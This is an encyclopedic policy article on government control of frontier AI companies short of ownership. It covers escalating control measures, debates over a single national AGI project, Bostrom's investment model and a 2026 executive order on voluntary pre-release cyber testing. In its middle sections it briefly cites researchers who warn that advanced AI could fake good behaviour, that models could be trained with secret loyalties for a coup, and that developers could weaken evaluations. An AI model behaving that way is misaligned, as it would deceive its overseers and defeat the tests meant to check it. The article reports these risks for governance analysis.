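# Soft nationalization: government control of frontier AI companies short of ownership

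## What soft nationalization means and how it differs from government ownership

Soft nationalization is the gradual extension of government control over a private company's direction and products, through many separate measures, while the company stays privately owned. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke applied the term to the American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. They contrasted it with total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control of a company or an industry. They expected Washington to increase its control in steps as national security concerns grew, with total nationalization as a last resort. They endorsed none of the measures they listed, but left open recommending some after more research.

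Until early 2026, it was mostly specialists who asked when a government would decide that an AI company matters too much to stay in private hands. Then the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic fell out over military use of Anthropic's models. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review, credits that dispute with making the public ask the same question. It also warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and people do use it for quite different arrangements.

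### Models, weights and the agencies involved

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Few companies build them; the American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of data through specialized chips, often for months, while software adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. After training, the developer may sell access over the internet and keep the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

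Once a model is trained, a spy can copy it and the company's own staff can use it, even before its public release. A government that reviews only releases does nothing about either. To act sooner, it has to intervene in training or in security at the company's data centres.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, defines it by the ability to do complex knowledge work at or above human level. Superintelligence normally means systems much smarter than any human. Since September 2026 the US government has used the term differently, because an executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with no change of legal meaning for now (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*).

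Several US bodies already have some power over these companies. The Commerce Department runs export controls on commercial technology, so it can require firms to get a licence before sending products or technical data abroad. It also houses the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed CAISSI after the September order. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

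CAISI is small for that job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials also told the AP anonymously that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for military use and can write conditions into its contracts. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems, so its staff have direct experience of hacking. In October 2026 President Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI risks.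 Its vice chairs include a senior Pentagon official and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* in Hindustan Times.

### Owning a company and controlling it

Owners normally control what they own, but a government can also control a company without owning it. When the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac faced collapse in 2008, a federal regulator took charge of both and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their shares. Cheng and Katzke emphasized this distinction between control and ownership when discussing their paper with readers. They thought the government probably cared about only a few kinds of control, such as control over AI for cyber operations and weapons, and over what reaches China. They argued that it could have this control while owning little or nothing and leaving civilian products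 mostly alone. They were unsure what ownership would add, given the legal and political difficulties.

An obvious objection to the label is that most American industries are heavily regulated, yet nobody calls them half-nationalized. Proponents of the term accepted this point for many of the milder measures, especially monitoring, and admitted that they were stretching one name to cover the whole range of government involvement. The term makes more sense for a combination of measures than for any single one. A drug company needs federal approval to sell a medicine but decides for itself which diseases to work on. Soft nationalization is a reasonable name once officials can steer what a company builds and who gets it.

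### A ladder of measures

Their list has thirteen groups of measures, and the options within each group run roughly from ordinary regulation towards full government control. Three groups concern governance (oversight, management and joint projects), four concern operations (limits on development, customers, uses and computing power), four concern security (personnel, research information, cybersecurity and containment of the models themselves), and two are financial (shareholding, and special rules on profits and tax). The table gives the options at each end of the range for six groups, with any precedent they cite in brackets.

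| Group | Mildest rung | Strongest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Real-time data on key metrics, customer use and incidents (the enforcement division of the Securities and Exchange Commission) | Permanent government liaisons inside the company (resident inspectors at nuclear plants) |
| Management | Standing government advisers to the leadership (Defense Science Board) | Government approval or appointment of executives (Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008) |
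| Development limits | Reports on very large training runs and capability breakthroughs | A ban on training above a threshold (US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous) |
| Customer limits | Disclosure of major customers and what they do with the models | A government agency as sole distributor (Energy Department management of uranium) |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports to a federal agency (a standard clause in defence contracts) | Audits in which government teams try to break in (annual federal security audits) |
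| Shareholding | A minority stake of 10 to 25 per cent | Purchase of all the equity (the railway company Conrail, 1976) |

Much of the policy debate concerns the intermediate levels of control. Limits on development might require a company to get approval before a large training run, or to hold a licence that it must renew regularly, on the model of federal drug approval. Limits on customers include identity checks like those that banks perform, approval of particular contracts, and blacklists of foreign buyers. Government shareholding can take the form of a "golden share", a special share with a veto over major decisions, or, at a higher level, majority ownership, as at General Motors in 2009. At the highest level of shareholding, soft nationalization becomes total nationalization, so there is no clear line between the two.

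Besides the cybersecurity measures in the table, security controls could cover personnel and research information. The mildest personnel measure is to require security clearances for key researchers, as with defence contractors. The most extreme is for the government to allocate AI talent centrally, which Cheng and Katzke call unprecedented and compare to conscription. The government might also classify research findings, as it did with stealth aircraft, or own the intellectual property.

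Some precedents match their level of control better than others. Resident inspectors are a close match because they are officials who already work full time at privately run plants. The gain-of-function moratorium is a looser match because it paused federal funding for certain experiments, which is much weaker than forbidding private companies to do research with their own money. The precedents for deep financial control were rescues. Conrail took over bankrupt railways, General Motors was bankrupt, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were close to it. In each case the government had leverage because the company needed its money, and it would not have that leverage over a thriving AI company.

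### How the measures combine

Most of these measures would do little alone, and Cheng and Katzke wrote three hypothetical scenarios to show them used in combination. In the second, set in late 2029, US intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones that could get through missile and air defences. The news leaks and alarms the public, and the US government, which had mostly funded exploratory research, realises it is behind.

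The government responds with five measures. It expands a development partnership with the AI companies and requires them to put substantial resources into military work. It makes security clearances compulsory for key researchers and engineers, and restricts the research that companies may share with countries outside its alliances. It places its own representatives on the companies' boards. It also requires permits to own or use the most advanced chips, having found existing export controls too weak to stop smuggling.

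The government acquires no shares, but by the end of the forecast it has a say in what the companies work on, who does the work, where the results go and who gets the hardware. As the chip permits show, officials turn to a stronger measure when a milder one fails. The board members' task is to make sure that company output speeds up defence projects and stays secure. Nobody asks them to slow anything down, because the forecast assumes that the United States will not slow frontier AI on its own without an agreement that includes China. Soft nationalization of this kind could give the state great power over AI companies and do little for safety.

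The other two scenarios are at the mild and severe ends of the range. In the mild one, set in 2027, foreign governments lure away top researchers, and Washington restricts where those researchers may work and travel. In the severe one, set in 2035, Washington totally nationalizes only one company, buying a small biotech start-up whose AI makes bioweapons easy to design. It then bans or licenses similar work everywhere else.

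### Why they doubted total nationalization

Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons to doubt that the government would take over the companies. First, they thought policymakers would fear for the American lead, because a takeover would remove the competition and variety of approaches that had helped to produce it, and because Washington had leaned towards markets since the 1980s. Second, they expected unprecedented practical, legal and political obstacles. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and had integrated their AI laboratories with the rest of their businesses, and Nvidia, which supplied about 80 per cent of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Third, they thought a mix of lesser measures would meet the government's security aims at much lower cost.

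Two years later, the argument from free-market conviction looks the weakest. In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and when Trump was asked in a later interview about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape, in *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a plan for leading AI companies to give American sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis treats the administration's many market interventions as one evolving pattern. Still, a stake of 5 or 9.9 per cent is below even the lowest rung on the shareholding ladder.

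The argument that nationalization would cost too much has grown stronger, as OpenAI is now seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The claim that lesser measures will suffice depends on how frightened the government becomes, and critics reply that legal and financial obstacles would not stop a government that was truly alarmed about superintelligence. Some people openly advocate total nationalization. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

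### Aschenbrenner's rival forecast

Cheng and Katzke were responding to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on keeping superintelligent systems under human control. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, concern builds as models improve, until Washington is convinced by a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems by itself. The leading laboratories then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

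He thought a private company could not do the job. Anyone who stole the weights of a superintelligent model would have a copy of the superintelligence, and he doubted that any company could keep them from Chinese intelligence without the state's help. He also thought no chief executive should personally command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. And he expected an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors and the situation changes every week, too fast for officials to write safety standards. He therefore dismissed plans for licensing and safety standards, which are intermediate forms of government control, as "a category error".

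Cheng and Katzke's forecast and Aschenbrenner's are closer on ownership than they first appear. Cheng and Katzke describe his project as one that would consolidate and nationalize all frontier research, but he wrote that it need not be literal nationalization. He compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or to a joint venture between cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government. Some versions of that would count as soft nationalization under Cheng and Katzke's definition. The forecasts differ more on form and pace. Aschenbrenner expects a single merged effort after a sudden shock, while Cheng and Katzke expect separate companies to go on competing under a growing number of controls. Like them, he called his main claim descriptive, but he also argued that the project was the only sane option, so his forecast is also advocacy in a way that theirs is not.

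Aschenbrenner's idea found some official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts this recommendation and makes its own case for deeper government involvement. Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027, on which the timetable rests. Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, and by early November 2026 the government had not merged the laboratories. Its newest AI body had instructions to coordinate agencies and write a report.

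## Why some AI safety researchers prefer oversight to a government project

Aschenbrenner called a single government-led project the only sane option. Some researchers who share his fears about superintelligence would rather leave development with several companies and oversee them much more closely. Whether that is wiser depends on what would change if the companies merged. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examines that question at length in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its authors, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describe it as a rough research note and invite criticism.

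### One Western project or several

Companies racing each other to AGI have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A single project would have no domestic rival, but Hadshar and Davidson think this would improve safety less than it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other too, and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies may look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, or build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether these pressures would outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

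A government project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might speed up American development and so reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead has less need to rush and can pause later. Hadshar and Davidson care most about a pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think AI would first threaten humanity's survival. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy or a lack of competing ideas might slow the American project, and China might obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

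These researchers are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A project without competitors would gather more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to spot malpractice. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would get worse AI. It would also be closer to the White House, because the President's attention would no longer be divided among several companies. At worst, a small group with sole control of the best AI could stage a coup. It could prepare by training the systems to have secret loyalties to one person or faction, and fewer independent experts would be around to find them.

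Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a government can go back on a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

They are also undecided on information security. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several companies combined. The government could also provide strong security to separate companies, or require it. They expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal, but they also expect thieves to try harder. They infer that a merger would do more to keep weights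 from weaker groups than from China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to steal them.

They think it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, for example if separate companies prove impossible to secure, if regulation fails to curb racing, or if China speeds up less than they expect.

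They also put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. A reader who thinks the danger is greater might accept more concentrated power to reduce it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*.

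Hadshar and Davidson don't think centralization is inevitable, which is the reason some people give for centralizing early. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. If one company pulled far ahead by using AI to improve AI, the government could limit its lead by requiring it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

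They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and they suggest a hybrid of each kind. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Alternatively, separate companies could need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI, which amounts to soft nationalization. They already assume a good deal of government control in their best guess, since they rely on Washington to secure the companies and limit racing between them. If Washington did neither, much of the case against a single project would disappear. They also admit that the good versions of both arrangements probably depend on a competent government.

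### Keeping power divided

Forethought later developed the argument about power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and that developers share their models' capabilities with several independent parties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could eventually absorb the private developers. It argues that the partnership would improve security and legitimacy, but concedes that the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

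With only four developers, power is already concentrated. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher reply directly to Davidson and Hadshar on this point. Both work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit mainly concerned with catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI. They expect massive economic inequality even with several developers. They grant that having several developers may make a seizure of power less likely, but say that somebody determined to seize it could still use tools such as extortion. They call the net effect on the distribution of power unclear.

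Another reply is that voters choose presidents but not chief executives. For a related reason, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett proposed nationalizing parts of the industry in May 2026. They feared that a handful of firms would turn economic power into political power, according to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported in 2026 that Sam Altman had also said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

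Oversight can itself concentrate power. Having several companies limits the government's power only while they stay independent of it. If one administration decides who may train models, sits on every board and approves every large customer, it has much of the power that a single government project would give it, over all the companies at once. The argument for divided power therefore supports some of the measures Cheng and Katzke describe far better than others. It is stronger for reporting rules and outside testing than for government power to appoint executives, because only the first two leave a company free to refuse an improper request.

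### Comparing rival developers

When there are several developers, evaluators can compare their models. If three companies' models can break into a test network and a fourth company reports that its similar model cannot, the evaluators have a reason to test the fourth model again. Hadshar and Davidson put more weight on scrutiny from rival companies, which understand the technology and gain from exposing each other. If one company shows that a careful method is affordable, its competitors also lose the excuse that it is too expensive.

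Barnett and Scher explain that companies could defeat such tests by making little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, handing over a weaker version, skipping important tests or keeping quiet about the results. Comparing companies would catch one that did this, but not several that did it together. The authorities would also need proof that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested.

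Misalignment is a harder problem. Barnett and Scher argue that nobody can yet inspect a model's motives, and that an advanced system could fake good behaviour convincingly. If they are right, evaluators comparing four models would learn a lot about hacking ability, which they can measure, but very little about what the models would do if nobody could stop them.

A single project could have outside scrutiny too. Barnett and Scher suggest whistleblowers and external verification to make sure a national project keeps its commitments. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. But the project's staff would have to accept this scrutiny voluntarily or under orders from above, and they would have no competitor looking for their mistakes.

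### Keeping talent and speed in the companies

If development stays in the companies, the people who are good at it can carry on much as before. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that private development under government rules would meet less resistance from company leaders, staff and investors than a Manhattan Project would, and would not need massive public funding. A columnist in The Business Times argued in July 2026 that government would be slower, because bureaucracies are built for caution and accountability, not for the trial and error that produces breakthroughs.

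For people worried about safety, though, slowness may be an advantage. If a government project delayed superintelligence by several years, researchers would have more time to work on controlling it. Speed helps safety only in the way Hadshar and Davidson describe, by building a lead that somebody later uses to proceed more cautiously. Companies under commercial pressure may not use it that way, and a government preoccupied with China may not either. Researchers might also lose the freedom to work elsewhere. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* raises the possibility that a project could monopolize computing power, which would effectively ban frontier training outside it.

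### Undoing a mistake

A government can repeal or tighten a reporting rule, but it would find it much harder to break up a merged project and recreate the companies it had absorbed, since their teams and customers would have dispersed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that an incautious and insecure project might damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Barnett and Scher also point out that turning a national project towards a halt might require the people in charge to give up power. The proposal for an allied partnership addresses the risk of a bad merger by moving in stages, so that private developers join fully only if the partnership goes well.

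The counterargument is that the worst mistakes would be technical, and no government could undo them. Nobody can recall model weights once someone has stolen or published them. Barnett and Scher add that each new group with access to powerful AI makes a coordinated pause harder, because more parties must agree to it. A government that moves cautiously, step by step, might therefore keep all its legal options open and still lose the chance of a coordinated pause, which matters most.

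### Regulated companies still race

The best argument for a single project is that it could slow down without losing to a domestic rival. Bostrom describes a leading developer whose alignment team needs time to test extra safeguards. If other companies are close behind, pausing may only let a less careful one take the lead.

Having more developers also creates more chances for one of them to make a fatal error. Suppose, for illustration, that any project that builds AGI has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. With four independent projects, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. To match the risk of a single project, each of the four would have to cut its own risk to about 2.6 per cent. The failures would not be independent, because the companies use similar methods and would probably share blind spots, and this would bring the total risk closer to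 10 per cent. Each project's risk might also fall with healthy competition or rise with racing.

Regulators could address the race between companies directly. Barnett and Scher list mandatory safety standards, central allocation of computing power, limits on the number of firms, and sharing of windfall profits so that winning matters less. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Because he runs a leading competitor, his proposal suggests that companies cannot easily slow down on their own. A government project would not necessarily find it easier, since it would still be racing China.

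A regulator strong enough to stop the race would decide who trains what and when. Several companies under that regulator would then differ little on safety from a single project with several teams. The remaining differences would be that the companies had separate owners and staff and could take the regulator to court.

### MIRI's governance team and the global halt

Barnett and Scher reject both a government race to superintelligence and anything like current policy. They compare four scenarios and rate how much each exposes the world to four dangers. The ratings are their own, and the paper does not represent the views of MIRI as a whole.

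| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule, such as a global dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt, using an "Off Switch" built in advance | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival powers deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

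In this table, a national project scores better than light-touch regulation only on misuse, because one secure project could keep dangerous models from spreading. It scores worse on war and lasting bad rule, and no better on loss of control. By these scores, someone who agreed with Barnett and Scher about the dangers but thought a halt impossible would have little reason to want a national project, unless they worried most about terrorists with bioweapons.

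Their table has no row for soft nationalization. Light-touch regulation, as they define it, can include security requirements and military contracts, but it leaves chief executives or company boards in charge. They consider it untenable because they expect AI to affect national security so much that governments will step in. They also expect foreign states to steal the models and companies to keep racing. Closer oversight would address part of this, since the government could secure the model weights and allocate the chips. It would not address their main objection, that no inspector can yet tell a safe superhuman system from an unsafe one. Without a reliable test, a regulator with a veto would have to guess or forbid every system above some level of capability.

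Some AI safety researchers recommend a halt, a worldwide ban on developing and deploying frontier AI that would last until researchers had solved the technical problems, possibly for decades. Because the political will for a halt does not exist, they ask governments to first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to impose one. It would include ways to monitor large collections of chips and check that other countries were complying. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want this capacity, because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI.

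Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan is hard to carry out, delays the benefits of AI, and leaves open how development would eventually resume. They also accept that a government could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends. The low ratings for a halt assume that the major powers have already accepted it, and getting them to accept it is the hard part. Still, Barnett and Scher ask which modest government actions could make a later halt easier, and their examples, export controls and transparency reports, could also appeal to people who want oversight for its own sake.

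### Bostrom's widely held companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading ownership as well as power. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by their host government and sell shares to investors all over the world. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Rivals with a stake would have less reason to race recklessly or sabotage the companies, and rich and influential shareholders would have a reason to oppose confiscation.

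He has in mind heavier regulation than most industries face. The US government could stop a company from releasing an unsafe product, shut down work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. He thinks AI may move too fast for ordinary rule-making, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or placing officials inside the company. He says his model could go as far as soft nationalization.

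Bostrom's model differs in that the government would also pledge not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force out foreign shareholders. He hopes for what he calls a "dual veto", in which company and government each have enough power to block the other. To make the pledges believable, he suggests placing data centres and model weights abroad. He also considers a system in which the data centres would run only while enough countries in a chosen group kept sending coded approval, so that the group could shut them down if the US government broke its promises.

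He also claims that his model is fairer than nationalization. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, and a purely American project would exclude everyone else. He compares the inequality of the two models using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. A US project in which every American had the same stake would score about 0.96, and he estimates that world share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. The gap is small, and he is comparing shares of profit with shares of political control, which are different goods. Control might also be more concentrated than ownership, because his example includes special shares with 1,000 votes each, which the company could give to its founders.

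Bostrom holds the proposal without great conviction and calls it basically the status quo, or an improved version of it. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or many, so his model leaves open whether companies would race. Many companies would still compete with one another. Washington could instead license one company and suppress the rest, but the result would have most of the advantages and dangers of a single project, with shareholders added. The promise of restraint is also hardest to believe when it matters most, because a government that thought superintelligence was close would probably not let foreign countries keep the ability to switch off its data centres.

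## The 2026 executive order on voluntary review before release

Bostrom wants the government to be able to stop an unsafe release. No federal law gives American officials a general power to do this, but companies can choose to let government staff test a model before the public can use it. In June 2026 President Trump expanded this system of pre-release review by executive order, a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The review remains voluntary, but critics on both left and right think it already works as a licence.

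### Testing agreements since 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first formal agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then called the US AI Safety Institute. Each company's memorandum gave the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

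The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The testing continued, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A new administration can easily change the purpose of a voluntary agreement. In 2024 officials had talked mostly about safety risks and how to reduce them, but now they talked about national security and the state of international competition.

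Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, which can hide what it is able to do. Without them, testers can estimate what a criminal could achieve after getting around the refusals. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST did not disclose whether testers ever receive the model weights.

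CAISI said that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not yet released. The count appears to include tests done after release, so it is a poor measure of how many models the government tested early enough to affect a release. NIST did not disclose whether any result had changed or delayed a release.

CAISI then lost standing just as testing became a priority. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Between the two departures, the Commerce Department took the section on the May agreements off its website without explanation.

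In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter released by Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), objected to the pause, arguing that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an Associated Press story in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

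### What the order asks of developers

The administration changed course because models had become good at hacking. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns defending government networks, but Section 3 deals with AI developers.

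Under that section, agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark that measures a model's skill at cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, lead the work. Several White House officials and NIST's director have only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, which has had testing agreements for two years. Because only cyber ability counts, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

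The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stressed that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian regulator such as NIST. Read strictly, the order gives the director control only of the threshold, but Washington Technology, in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and several lawyers take it to include the decision on each model. The NSA has the expertise, but it is habitually secretive and has its own use for a model that can break into other people's computers.

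The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer that joins can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

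The order sets the 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, although most news reports describe them as a window before public release, which may come much later. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners' early access may last, so a developer and the government could agree to keep a model within a small circle indefinitely. That is the most ambitious reading, and the order would still let a developer sell to everyone after a month. But because the rules leave the partner stage open, much depends on what officials ask for informally.

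The order also sets no safety standard that covered models must meet before release. A model's score determines only whether the order covers it, and the order doesn't specify what happens if testers find something alarming. Because the framework deals only with sharing models, it doesn't address internal use or theft.

### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section shall be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It does not stop agencies from using powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this a stark contradiction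 of the order. The controls contradicted the spirit of the order, but probably not its text. Developers could not have enforced section 3(c) in court anyway, because section 5 also rules out any new legal rights against the government.

Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have gone further on his own. He cited no statute that would support a permit system, and the courts would quickly have stopped one without a plausible basis in law. So the clause gave up a power that the order could not have created. It still had political value as a signal to an industry that had feared an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration.

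Participants also take some risks. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says they may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and results in simulated attacks. It also warns that a government store of these details would attract hackers. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property but leaves the specifics to the framework.

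### The draft Trump did not sign

Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but backed out. That draft gave the government 90 days of access to a model, and the signed order cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Press reports described the shorter window as critical to winning over a sceptical industry. Three months is a long wait in a market where rivals release new models several times a year. But testers may miss risks in the shorter window, and the Congressional Research Service lists too short a review among the order's possible gaps.

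Little else seems to have changed. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, finds the signed order almost identical to the leaked draft apart from the window. According to the commentary, Trump refused the draft in May because he thought it too regulatory. It treats the signing as a win for officials concerned about safety and a loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing", named after David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. This places Sacks among the opponents of such rules, but it is weak evidence that he personally stopped the May draft. If he did, he gained the industry 60 days but otherwise failed, because the draft came back within weeks with its structure intact.

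### A framework that the White House kept to itself

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and the administration refused to publish the framework even though it is not. According to The Next Web, the official said that the White House need not share a document with everyone merely because it is unclassified. On 4 August staff reviewed the framework in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

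Some secrecy makes sense, because hackers could use a published cyber benchmark to test and improve their own systems. But officials could publish the rules on who must be told what, and how a company may object, without revealing the test questions. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for roughly that. They wanted a public framework and asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal. They also warned that unpredictable limits on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

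Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly from press reports. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, it applies only to proprietary models and excludes open ones, whose weights anyone can download. If so, this is a large gap, because a check before release matters more for open models, which a company cannot take back as it can switch off a faulty proprietary one.

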